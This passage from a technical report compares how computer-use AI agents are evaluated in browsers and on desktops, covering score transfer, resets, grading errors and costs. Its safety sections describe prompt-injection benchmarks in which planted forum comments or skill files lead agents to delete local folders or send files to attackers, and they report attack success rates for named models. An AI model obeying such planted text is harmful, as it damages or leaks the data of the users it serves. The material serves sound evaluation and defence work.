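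When GPT-5.4 worked on screen, giving it the exact menu paths for 176 tasks made it about a fifth faster but raised its success rate only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task. Written plans had helped Claude much more in SCUBA. GPT-5.4 may already have been able to navigate the programs in *GUI vs. CLI*, whereas the older Claude model may have needed help with Salesforce's less familiar settings.

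Even this experiment changed more than the interface. The command agents ran inside Codex and Claude Code, complete coding assistants with their own ways of managing a task, while the on-screen agents used a different program. In three of the comparisons, both agents used the same model, but the rest of the agent still differed.

A grading program can favor one side even when both sides use it. One task asked the agent to add a sphere to an engineering drawing and label it "Planet". FreeCAD's graphical interface gives a new sphere the internal name "Sphere", and the grading program checked for that name. The command agent failed because it created the object with the internal name "Planet", although the task never mentioned an internal name. A browser-desktop comparison could have the same problem if the final-state check looked for a file in the Downloads folder, because a desktop browser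 normally saves files there but a Playwright harness may save them elsewhere.

In both studies, engineering work on the interface greatly affected the scores. The rebuilt parser made many SCUBA tasks possible for browser agents, and the repaired commands raised GPT-5.5's score by 21 points. Evaluators who find a large gap between the two levels should therefore check whether both harnesses received equal engineering work before concluding that one level is better.

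### Whether a web score predicts a desktop score

ScaleCUA-32B, the largest agent that Liu and colleagues trained in 2025, did much better on websites than in desktop programs. With a limit of 50 steps, it completed 47.4% of the tasks in their revised web benchmark, 17.7% of OSWorld's tasks on Ubuntu and 7.1% of a set of macOS tasks. These results suggest that it is risky for an evaluator with limited time to test an agent only on websites and assume that it will do about as well in desktop programs.

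Unlike SCUBA, this comparison uses the same model and observation format throughout, because ScaleCUA-32B worked from screenshots in every test. A shortage of desktop material is also an unlikely explanation, since desktop software made up the largest part of the model's training data.

The agent could evidently read the screens. On the hardest of three sets of multiple-choice questions about screenshots, it answered 94.0% correctly for websites, 96.4% for Linux and 96.5% for macOS. Answering a question about a Mac window is much easier than completing a task in it, but these scores make it unlikely that the agent failed on macOS simply because the windows looked unfamiliar.

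The Ubuntu and macOS tasks may have been harder, though. They come from separate benchmarks with their own programs and grading, while the researchers had revised the web benchmark so that an agent could solve every task from the screen. Without human scores under the same conditions, we can't tell how much of the gap between 47.4% on one set of tasks and 7.1% on another is due to the platform and how much is due to the difficulty of the tasks.

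Difficulty varies just as much between web benchmarks. Surfer 2, a screenshot-based agent that H Company presented in 2025, scored 97.1% on WebVoyager and 69.6% on WebArena, two web benchmarks, and 60.1% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. The gap between its two web scores is almost three times the gap between its WebArena and OSWorld scores. Someone who knew only the WebVoyager score would have overestimated the agent's performance on other websites as well as on the desktop.

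The small open models in SCUBA had the opposite problem. Dai and colleagues chose UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-7B partly because they had done well on OSWorld. Both still worked from desktop screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard, but UI-TARS completed only eight of the 300 Salesforce tasks and OpenCUA only two. Their desktop scores did not predict their performance in a web application. UI-TARS also lost some points for answering questions in Chinese characters, an error unrelated to clicking or navigation.

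More recent agents score far higher, but it is no easier to infer performance on one benchmark from a score on another. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026) listed a best result of 97.7% in August for Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. It also listed best desktop results of 86.0% for the repaired version of OSWorld and 20.6% for the much longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0. An evaluator could not have told from the web score which desktop result better reflected the work a particular company needed. Yutori warns that scores from different environments, step limits and grading methods are not directly comparable.

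### Comparable tasks on several platforms

OS-Omni, the benchmark that Shen and colleagues released in November 2026, deals with some of these problems. Its 48 tasks per platform are of roughly similar difficulty, and every agent worked from screenshots with up to 300 steps per task.

In OS-Omni, "web" refers to the kind of task, not to browser-level control. The web tasks run in Chrome on an Ubuntu virtual machine, so comparing the web and Ubuntu columns mainly compares performance on different software. This is useful for finding out whether a web score predicts a desktop score, but it can't show what an agent would lose if it could reach only the web page.

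The three leading models' scores fell sharply between Ubuntu and macOS. The other six models were weaker and often even less consistent:

| Model | Web | Ubuntu | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 45.8% | 68.8% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.9% | 62.5% | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
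| Qwen 3.8 9B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all nine models, the web score is a good guide to which agents are strong. Its correlation with each of the three desktop scores is between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. But much of this correlation arises because the models differ so widely, with one completing no tasks and others completing most of them. An evaluator choosing an agent usually wants to compare models that are closer together.

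A company that chooses an agent for its Windows computers by web score may pick the weaker one. GLM-5.3 completed 22 web tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 11, but on Windows GLM completed only three and DeepSeek completed 11.

An agent's web score doesn't reliably predict its desktop score either. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the web, almost the same on Ubuntu, and 50% on macOS. The operating system can matter more than whether the task is on a website, so "desktop" is too broad a category to predict a score for.

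Only two of the 48 Ubuntu tasks use programs that Shen and colleagues wrote themselves, so those programs can't account for the high Ubuntu scores. The programs are used in 33 tasks on Windows, 27 on macOS and all 48 on the web. Agents also did well on the web, so the programs don't fully explain the low Windows and macOS scores either.

The tasks were not perfectly matched. People needed an average of 89 steps on macOS, the most of any platform timed, compared with about 68 across the desktop and phone platforms. Extra steps give an agent more chances to make a mistake. However, people also finished the macOS tasks fastest, in about 165 seconds, and succeeded on 79.8% of them, so the tasks were not obviously harder for people.

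Combining the platforms' results into one score can hide these differences, and the weighting can change which agent ranks first. OS-Omni also has 12 workflows that use a desktop computer and an Android phone together. Claude Opus 5.5 completed ten of these and GPT-6 Astra completed seven. If those 12 workflows count as much as each set of 48 tasks, Claude leads with an average of 68.5% to 66.1%, but if all 300 tasks count equally, GPT-6 Astra leads by 201 tasks to 200.

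## Resetting, grading and paying for the runs

A benchmark score means little unless every run starts from the same state and the grading program correctly detects success. An evaluator has more to restore and inspect on a desktop than on a web page. A desktop also needs a larger machine, but the machine is usually a small part of the cost because most of the money and time goes to the AI model.

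### Restoring the starting state

Suppose an agent has to order one desk lamp from a test shop. If the previous agent's order is still in the account, a check for a lamp order could pass before the new agent has done anything. Evaluators have three common ways to clear up between runs:

| Reset | What it restores | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| New browser session | Cookies, logins and open tabs | Orders, posts and other records on the website's server |
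| Restored website container | The site's pages and database | Other websites and the agent's own computer |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | Files, settings, programs and open windows | Everything outside the machine |

The simplest reset is to open a new browser session, but that would leave the lamp order in the shop's database. If the evaluator hosts the shop in a container, as WebArena does, restarting the container from its original copy removes the order.

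Desktop tests usually rely on a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole machine. In OSWorld, each task's snapshot records the files, open programs and window layout, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). Restoring it undoes everything the agent did on the machine, including unexpected changes. It doesn't undo what the agent did elsewhere, such as sending an email from a real account.

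Tests on Salesforce have this problem at both levels of control, because the records are on Salesforce's servers. Dai and colleagues used free developer accounts for SCUBA. The only way to fully reset such an account is to create a new one, which would be impractical for hundreds of runs, so they downloaded the account's configuration files at the start. After each run, they compare these with the current files and revert the ones the agent changed.

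In one SCUBA task, the agent has to define a sales territory, and must first switch on the territory feature if it is off. If an earlier agent switched it on and the reset missed it, the next agent gets an easier task. Dai and colleagues can reset task by task because they know which settings each task should change. However, an agent that changes an unrelated setting by mistake might leave that change in place for later runs.

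### Live websites

Evaluators can't reset a public website, and it may change between two runs of the same test. A shop may redesign its checkout or stop selling the product named in the task. Results can also depend on where the test runs. Some American news sites turned away visitors from the European Union after its data-protection law took effect in 2018, so a test run on a rented server in Frankfurt could fail where the same test in Ohio would succeed.

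Many sites also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated programs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes a run on AssistantBench, a set of questions that agents answer by searching the open web. The agent was looking for a restaurant. It got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo, then tried Google and got a CAPTCHA. The benchmark recorded a failure, although the run is almost no evidence of whether the agent could have found the restaurant.

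A site may block an evaluator's network address if too many visits come from it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that training on live websites is prone to such blocks. In *CUA-Lite*, their open platform for testing and training agents, they instead used offline copies of WebVoyager's 15 websites, in a container whose databases reset whenever it starts. They acknowledge that the scores therefore measure performance on the copies, not on the live sites.

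Desktop tests that use live sites have the same problems. An evaluator who needs live sites can at least date each task and its expected answer, log the pages the agent visits, and count blocked runs separately. The log also helps show whether the agent came across the benchmark's own answers on the open web.

### Checking a web task and a saved file

The simplest web check compares page addresses. If the task is to open a shop's returns page, the harness can read the browser's address after the run and look for `/returns`. A strict comparison would reject `/returns?lang=en`, which may be the same page. An address also can't show whether the agent filled in a form correctly and saved it.

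To check whether an agent changed a record correctly, the grading program has to read that record. In one Salesforce task from SCUBA, the agent must move a sale called "Cloud Software Deal" to the stage "Value Proposition" and schedule a meeting with the client. Salesforce lets other programs read its data, so a grader can fetch the sale, compare its stage with the expected one and look for the new meeting. SCUBA also awards milestone scores, so an evaluator can see when an agent changed the stage but didn't schedule the meeting. The same check works for browser and desktop agents.

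After a desktop task, the evidence is often in a file. In the invoice example, if the hours are in cell B2 and the total is in D2, the grader could run:

```python
book = load_workbook("Invoices/July/invoice-0417-corrected.xlsx", data_only=True)
sheet = book.active
passed = sheet["B2"].value == 10 and sheet["D2"].value == 800
```

An agent that corrected the hours on screen but never saved the file would fail, as it should. But this check can also reject a correct invoice. With `data_only=True`, the grader reads the total that a spreadsheet program last calculated and stored. If D2 contains a formula and the agent edited the file with openpyxl, which doesn't calculate formulas, the file has no stored total and the grader reads D2 as empty. Opening and saving a copy in LibreOffice before the check would prevent this.

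The invoice task ends in the client's portal, so the grader also needs to check the browser. It can connect to the browser the agent left open, as OSWorld's harness does through Chrome's debugging port, without changing the agent's level of control. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on training computer-use agents, uses an AI evaluator that can reuse the agent's browser session, including its tabs. A new session might lack the login, and it wouldn't show a form the agent had filled in but not submitted. In one example, the evaluator finds the step in which the agent exported a PDF, confirms that the file exists and compares its contents with the original workbook.

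Some results, such as the look of an edited picture, have no single correct value. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses AI judges for these. The judges answer yes-or-no questions, and their answers account for 11.53% of the total score. Other benchmarks depend on judges much more. In CUA-Lite's version of WebVoyager, GPT-4.1 grades each run from the final answer and the last three screenshots, so it could miss a mistake the agent made earlier.

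### The July 2026 audit

For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, researchers in July 2026 sampled 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and reviewed the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. They concluded that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in seven the task or its environment was broken. Five more cases were unclear.

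| Benchmark | Type | Failures audited | Success rejected | Broken task | Wrongly scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Web | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Web | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | Live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | Enterprise | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| OSWorld | Desktop | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| **All** | | **150** | **16** | **7** | **15.3%** |

The three web benchmarks had a combined error rate of 18.8%, close to OSWorld's 17.5%. The audit gives no reason to think desktop tasks are harder to grade than web tasks, though the errors had different causes. WebArena's graders rejected acceptable answers because the wording didn't match. In one run, the grader failed the agent even though it had correctly listed five books recommended in a forum's top posts. OSWorld's graders missed valid solutions that their developers hadn't foreseen. One OSWorld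 task involved the battery percentage and was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery.

WorkArena's graders read records and fields in ServiceNow, a web application for businesses, and the audit found no errors there. This is some evidence for checking records where possible, but with only 24 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

The overall figure is also rough. Two AI models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to Claude Sonnet to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. The two models found 14 and 10 successes that the graders had rejected when given screenshots, but only eight and six without them.

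Raising every agent's score by the same proportion would be a mistake. The researchers looked only at failures, so they don't know how many passes were wrong. The share of failures that are wrongly scored also depends on how good the agent is. If two tasks in every 100 are impossible, they make up about 3% of the failures of an agent that fails 60 tasks, but 20% for an agent that fails 10. Near the top of a leaderboard, a gap of one or two points may come from faulty tasks.

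Most of the failures were genuine, and few of these (13.9%) were execution errors such as clicking the wrong control. The most common problem, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers also mark whether a failed run had completed the task at some point before the agent stopped. An agent that had completed the task needs to learn when to stop or how to format its answer, rather than how to use the website.

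### What step-by-step grading reveals

In OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues grade both the result and how the agent reached it. The benchmark has its own 305 tasks, which use an average of 3.45 programs each, far more than OSWorld's tasks do. Each task has about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews the whole run and decides which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible and whether the step helped. Claude Opus 5's lower score on OSWorld-Pro can't be put down to stricter grading alone, because the tasks are also harder.

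A check for only a finished document gives the same zero to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth. OSWorld-Pro distinguishes these failures by also measuring the share of subgoals completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the possible subgoals and Claude Opus 5 completed 85.6%, yet Claude finished slightly more whole tasks (75.7% against 74.8%). GPT-5.6 Sol evidently got further before failing, which the task scores alone don't show.

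Step-by-step grading also shows which kinds of action an agent handles poorly. For Claude Opus 4.7, 86.3% of clicks made progress towards a subgoal, but only 41.0% of drags and pointer movements did. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, 74.3% of drags and pointer movements made progress. MiniMax M3 did much better with the keyboard (78.2%) than with clicks (39.0%). An evaluator could use figures like these to predict which agents would benefit from a browser harness that replaces clicks and drags with commands.

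Some agents reach the right result very inefficiently. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 irrelevant steps. Agents also differ in how long they persist with an impossible subgoal, such as one that requires a menu option that doesn't exist. Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.5 steps on each impossible subgoal, and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.8. A final-state check that records only success or failure doesn't measure these wasted steps, although a user would have to wait and pay for them.

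The judge is reliable on the most important question, whether a subgoal was completed. It agreed with human annotators in 94.1% of cases, almost as often as a second person did (95.6%). It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, using that label about 5% of the time, compared with about 15% for people.

This kind of grading is expensive to develop. Wang and colleagues tested the judge using run labels that took people more than 5,000 hours to produce. Judging all 305 runs then cost about $250, or 82 cents each. Checking a saved file costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to use final-state checks for the main score and a judge to find out why agents fail.

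### The cost of the environment

To avoid the cost of running virtual machines, Zhou and colleagues rebuilt OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop as a container for CUA-Lite. They gave both versions the same limits on memory and processors and measured one of each:

| | Virtual machine | Container |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 31 GB | 6.8 GB |
| Memory when idle | 3.8 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Time to start | 29.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
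| Processor use when idle (share of one core) | 5.7% | 1.4% |

By these figures, a server with 64 GB of memory could hold 16 of the virtual machines or 106 of the containers. The real number of containers would be lower because each container uses more memory once an agent opens large programs.

The container reproduces the virtual machine closely but not perfectly. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 models on the same 332 tasks in both environments. The scores differed by 2.7 points on average, and the models ranked in almost the same order. GPT-5.5 scored 72.3% in the virtual machine and 67.9% in the container, so a company that compared its own container score with a published virtual-machine score could mistake a change of environment for a weaker agent. The containers also run only Linux, so a test on Windows still needs a virtual machine.

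A headless browser has no desktop to run, so it should need less memory than either, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure one. The machines may not limit how fast a test runs. Dai and colleagues ran many browsers or desktop containers at once and could finish all of SCUBA in under 90 minutes with models on their own hardware. With commercial models, the providers' request limits slowed them down, so adding more desktops or browsers would not have helped.

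*cua-speedrun* reports that OSWorld's harness takes 2.5 to 2.8 seconds to carry out each action and return a screenshot, including a fixed two-second pause that gives the program time to respond. The researchers built a faster version that returns the screenshot within 28 milliseconds, and tried it with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort.

The agent took longer per task, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5, even though the time spent on the environment fell from 12.7 seconds to 0.3, not counting pauses the agent requested. The model's cost rose from $0.53 to $0.91. Screenshots now arrived before the programs had finished responding. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, the agent received a screenshot without the window and had to request another one 5.8 seconds later. Current models seem poor at choosing how long to wait on such a fast system.

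### The cost of the model

Models take up most of the time in a run. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two agents on 39 OSWorld tasks. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took about 3% of the time for Agent S2 and 1% for GTA1. Nearly all the rest went to models that planned the next action, checked the last one or located controls on the screen.

GTA1's model calls cost an average of $2.43 per task. The agents resent the run's history to the model at every step, so the later steps in a long task could take three times as long as the early ones. Mistakes were therefore expensive. While trying to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome, GTA1 repeatedly chose the wrong part of the screen, in a loop that took 27 minutes and cost $8.47.

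The observation format also affects running time and cost. For Agent S2, building a desktop accessibility tree took 3 to 26 seconds, and the tree could add thousands of tokens to each request. Supplying structured text to a desktop agent will probably slow the runs, even if the text helps the agent.

Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, and used them to define an efficiency score:

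score = (1/n) Σ rₜ · (hₜ / aₜ) × (1 − f/S)

Here n is the number of tasks, rₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 if it didn't, hₜ and aₜ are the numbers of steps the person and the agent took, f is the average number of steps in failed runs and S is the step limit. If an agent completes a task in ten steps and a person needs four, the agent scores 0.4 on that task, before the penalty for steps wasted on failures. The best agent completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored only 15.6% for efficiency. Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that leading agents take at least 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. That figure is the ratio of the two percentages, so it includes the penalty for failed runs and probably overstates the extra steps in successful ones.

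Agents have since become much faster and cheaper. The table shows results from *cua-speedrun* on 50 OSWorld tasks. It counts the tokens the model generated, and the scores include partial credit.

| Agent and reasoning effort | Score | Time per task | Tokens per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 seconds | 1,564 | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 seconds | 1,579 | $0.53 |
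| Kimi K3, max | 89.6% | 444 seconds | 10,435 | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 seconds | 1,795 | $0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 75.6% | 119 seconds | 1,751 | $0.02 |

If a virtual machine costs 20 cents an hour to rent, GPT-6 Astra would use half a cent of machine time per task, about 1% of the total cost. Replacing the desktop with a browser would save almost nothing unless it also reduced the number of model calls. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the machine would account for about a quarter of the total, so a lighter environment is more worthwhile for very cheap models. Longer tasks raise the model's cost sharply. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra at high effort took about 15 minutes and cost $7.39 per task.

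Less reasoning doesn't always make a run faster. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work. Its score rose from 33.6% at low effort to 57.6% at medium.

In SCUBA, Claude Sonnet 4 used about 353,000 tokens per task through the browser and 458,000 on the desktop. The browser agent used slightly more tokens per step (14,700 against 13,000), perhaps because it received a text list of controls as well as a screenshot, but it averaged 24 steps per task, compared with 35 for the desktop agent. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives $3.35 per completed task in the browser and $5.33 on the desktop. As with the success rates, the level of control may not be the reason for the difference.

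Running fewer tasks is a more dependable way to save money. *cua-speedrun* selects a subset of tasks on which agents succeed and fail in patterns similar to those on the full benchmark. The researchers tested the method by leaving out one agent at a time and predicting its full score from the subset. For OSWorld, 50 of 295 tasks were enough to keep the agents in nearly the same order, which cut evaluation time by 84.9%. OSWorld 2.0 required 52 of 63 tasks, so evaluators can save much less on the benchmark where each run costs the most.

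## Safety tests at each level

An agent can complete its task and still do harm, for example by sending a private document to the wrong person. Safety tests check for such harm, but the level of control limits which kinds they can find. With browser-level control, the harness can record when the agent sends a message, makes a purchase or enters personal data on a website. The agent can't delete local files, change system settings or copy information from a web page into another program, so the test can't show whether it would.

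A desktop agent can cause all of these harms, but the evaluator will detect them only if the grading program inspects the right places. The two levels also overlap somewhat. Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences a browser agent can exploit its ability to download files. If the harness has a command that attaches files by path, the agent can also send a local file to a website.

### A planted instruction and a local folder

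Many safety tests use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent will read during a task. For example, a user might ask an agent to install a photo program by following the advice on a forum, where an attacker has posted a comment with an instruction to delete the photo folder first.

A browser-level agent can't install the program, so the evaluator would have to substitute a task such as summarising the advice. The table shows what each test would record.

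| What the agent would do on a desktop | Browser-level test | Desktop test that checks only the installation | Desktop test that also checks the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the comment and install the program | No harm | Success | Success, no harm |
| Delete the folder and install the program | No harm | Success | Success, harm |
| Try to delete the folder, fail, and install the program | No harm | Success | Success, no harm |
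| Never find the forum page | No harm | Failure | Failure, no harm |

The browser-level test gives the same result for an agent that would obey the comment and delete the folder as for one that would ignore the comment. The evaluator could search the agent's output for signs that it meant to obey. But an agent with only browser commands may not try to delete anything, so a lack of such signs isn't evidence that it would refuse on a desktop.

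### A browser-only benchmark

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) presents a browser-only benchmark with 24 multi-step tasks and 56 attack templates. Saban rewrote attack techniques from earlier papers by hand and planted them in eight self-hosted websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. A detector checks what the agent types, which addresses it visits and what it changes on the page.

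Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 followed none of the planted instructions in 140 multi-step runs, which puts the true success rate of these attacks below about 2.6%. This count excludes 18 runs that had no valid grading target. Two of those had registered as successful attacks, both on a bank task whose correct balance changed during the experiment. The detector can evidently identify successful attacks, since it recorded success rates of 6% to 7% against two older models on single-step tasks.

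Stronger attacks might succeed more often. Saban also tried an automated attacker that varied the planted text after each failure. It failed in all 100 runs, but it had only five attempts at each combination of task and attack. The attacks in *WASP*, an earlier browser benchmark, are similarly limited. According to *ceLLMate* (2025), which describes a sandbox for browser agents, *WASP* covers 21 attacker goals on two websites and uses fixed attacks that rarely succeed. *ceLLMate* instead uses scripts that carry out the attacker's goals directly, as a completely fooled agent would, which tests the defences around an agent regardless of its model.

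The same two models did much worse in a coding test, where Saban planted instructions in "skill files", documents that tell an agent how to do a kind of work. The most effective attack succeeded in all 40 runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one attack succeeded in 79 of 100 runs against GPT-5.4. The average success rate across attack methods was 33.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% against GPT-5.4.

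The results show that a model can resist planted text in a browser and obey it elsewhere. The comparison between browser and desktop was not controlled, because the attacks differed and an agent has more reason to trust a skill file than a stranger's comment on a website. A desktop agent also reads local documents and program windows, which a browser-level test does not include.

A browser test is a better guide to real use when the product also confines the agent to a browser. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on a family of computer-use models, describes a sandboxed browser that forms a security boundary between the browser and the user's machine. If the boundary holds, the agent can't delete the user's photo folder in real use, just as it can't in the test. A test of the model's behaviour on websites doesn't show whether the boundary holds.

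### Where desktop graders look

*OS-Harm*, an early desktop safety benchmark, covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and harmful mistakes by the model. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) focuses on harm that arises during ordinary tasks with no attacker. It adapts 40 OSWorld tasks into 45 new ones, keeping the user's instructions but changing the computer so that a convenient shortcut would cause damage.

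In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from the browser. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan added visits to other sites to the history, so deleting all of it completes the original task but also destroys records the user wanted to keep. The grader therefore extends the usual final-state check to things that should not have changed. Depending on the task, it compares files with their original contents, checks folder permissions or looks for copies where there should be none.

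Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the user's goal in all 45 tasks but broke at least one safety condition in 17 of them (37.8%). It would have received a perfect score under OSWorld's original checks. It did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something by mistake. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview reviewed each action before the harness carried it out, the number of unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15.

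These figures don't measure how often the agent would cause damage in everyday use, because every task contained a deliberate trap. The grader checks only for damage its developers anticipated. If the agent had cleared the right history but changed an unrelated setting, the run could still have counted as safe.

A desktop benchmark can leave out local harm entirely. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) runs 600 tasks on OSWorld's virtual machines, but both programs the agent needs are websites, a webmail service and a booking or ordering site. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and a client record shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning, so the agent has to combine the two facts before it confirms the booking.

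General-purpose models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max made the harmful booking or order in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, they did so in 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. Zhou and colleagues measured harm only from the site's server log, so a browser-level test could have recorded the same harm. An agent that deleted a local file along the way would have counted as safe.

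### From a website to the desktop

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for harms like the deleted photo folder. It connects an OSWorld virtual machine to copies of three websites: a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service. The user asks the agent to find information on one of the sites and use it on the computer, for example to install a program or change a setting. The attacker can plant text only where ordinary users can write, such as in a comment or a shared file.

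The benchmark pairs each of nine user tasks with each of 24 attacker goals. Each pair has four versions, because the user's instruction can be vague or specific and the planted text can be code or ordinary language, which gives 864 examples. Some attacks are meant to damage local files or stop the computer from working properly. Others are meant to send a local file to the attacker through one of the websites, so the attack crosses from the web to the desktop and back.

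A script inspects the computer and the websites to determine whether the attack succeeded. Unlike *OS-Harm*, Liao and colleagues did not rely on an AI judge for this, because the planted text could mislead the judge as well as the agent. They did use an AI judge to decide whether an agent had tried to carry out the attack, because the final state may not show an attempt.

In the main experiment, each agent started on the page with the planted text and had three runs per example. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in at least one run in 92.5% of examples and achieved it in 66.2%. OpenAI's Operator, which asks the user to approve critical actions and stops when it detects an attack, attempted it in 14.1% and achieved it in 7.6%. When Liao and colleagues simulated a user who approved everything, Operator's rates rose to 47.8% and 30.9%, so much of its safety depended on the user paying attention.

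### Attempted and completed harm

An agent may do no damage because it refuses an attacker's instructions or because it lacks the skill to carry them out. The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the attack in 74.4% of examples and completed it in 31.2%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted it less often (64.4%) but completed it more often (42.9%), because it was better at finishing the attacks it attempted.

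The gap between attempted and completed attacks was widest for stealing files, which takes several steps. No agent sent a file to the attacker through the forum or the file-sharing service, but GPT-4o tried to in 88% of the forum examples. An evaluator who counted only completed thefts would have rated every agent perfectly safe against these attacks.

Liao and colleagues also ran agents from the beginning of the task on 50 examples where earlier attacks had succeeded most often. They inspected each run to find out why an attack failed. The table arranges their counts as successive stages and includes a smaller set of runs for Claude Opus 4.5.

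| Agent | Runs | Reached the planted text | Tried to obey it | Completed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, with every action approved | 50 | 39 | 23 | 21 (42%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 35 | 32 | 25 (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50 | 39 | 30 | 24 (48%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 44 | 39 | 38 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 (50%) |

The rate of completed harm is the product of three others:

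P(harm) = P(reaches the text) × P(tries, having reached it) × P(succeeds, having tried)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the relevant page in 35 of 50 runs, attempted the harmful action in 32 of those and completed it in 25, giving an attack success rate of 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 found the page in all 50 runs, recognised the attack in 25 and completed the harmful action in the other 25, so its rate was also 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually avoided harm because it got lost or failed partway. If it had found every page and finished everything it tried, its rate would have been about 91%. These rates come from the most dangerous examples, so they overstate the risk across the whole benchmark. Anthropic has since released several newer models.

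Current models can also look safe because they do too little. In *SEAM*, GPT-6.1 Sol at high reasoning effort made the harmful choice in 0.2% of runs, but 93% of its runs hit the 40-step limit. Zhou and colleagues could distinguish inaction from caution because every task has a harmless twin. In the spa example, the twin's tub is at 32 °C, so the agent should make the booking. At low effort, the same model made the harmful choice more often, in 3.6% of runs, but completed 83.6% of the harmless twins.

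Incapable agents can also look more dangerous than they are. GPT-4o completed none of the multi-step tasks in the browser benchmark, even without an attack. One attack told it that the task was already finished, and the detector counted the resulting failure as a success for the attacker. For one set of 40 attack runs on the newer models, Saban therefore also reported separate results for the runs in which the agent completed the user's task. No attacks succeeded in these 28 runs, but with such a small sample, the true success rate could be up to about 12%.

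### Recent Claude models at both levels

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports attacks on the same models both in a browser and in computer-use environments, where the model operates a graphical interface directly. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without Anthropic's extra defences against prompt injection and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models reasoned before acting.

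| Model | Browser | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% (2 of 110) | 2.25% (4 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% (18 of 110) | 2.50% (6 of 14) |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the hardest model to fool in the browser, but in computer use it was much easier to fool than Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. A developer who chose a desktop agent based on the browser results would have picked one of the two weaker models for computer use.

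However, the level of control may not be the cause. In the computer-use test, the attacker had optimised its attacks on the same 14 scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. For the browser test, red-teamers (people hired to attack a system) developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them ten times per scenario on the newer models. Some results also reflect more than one model. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead, and 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks came in runs where this had happened.

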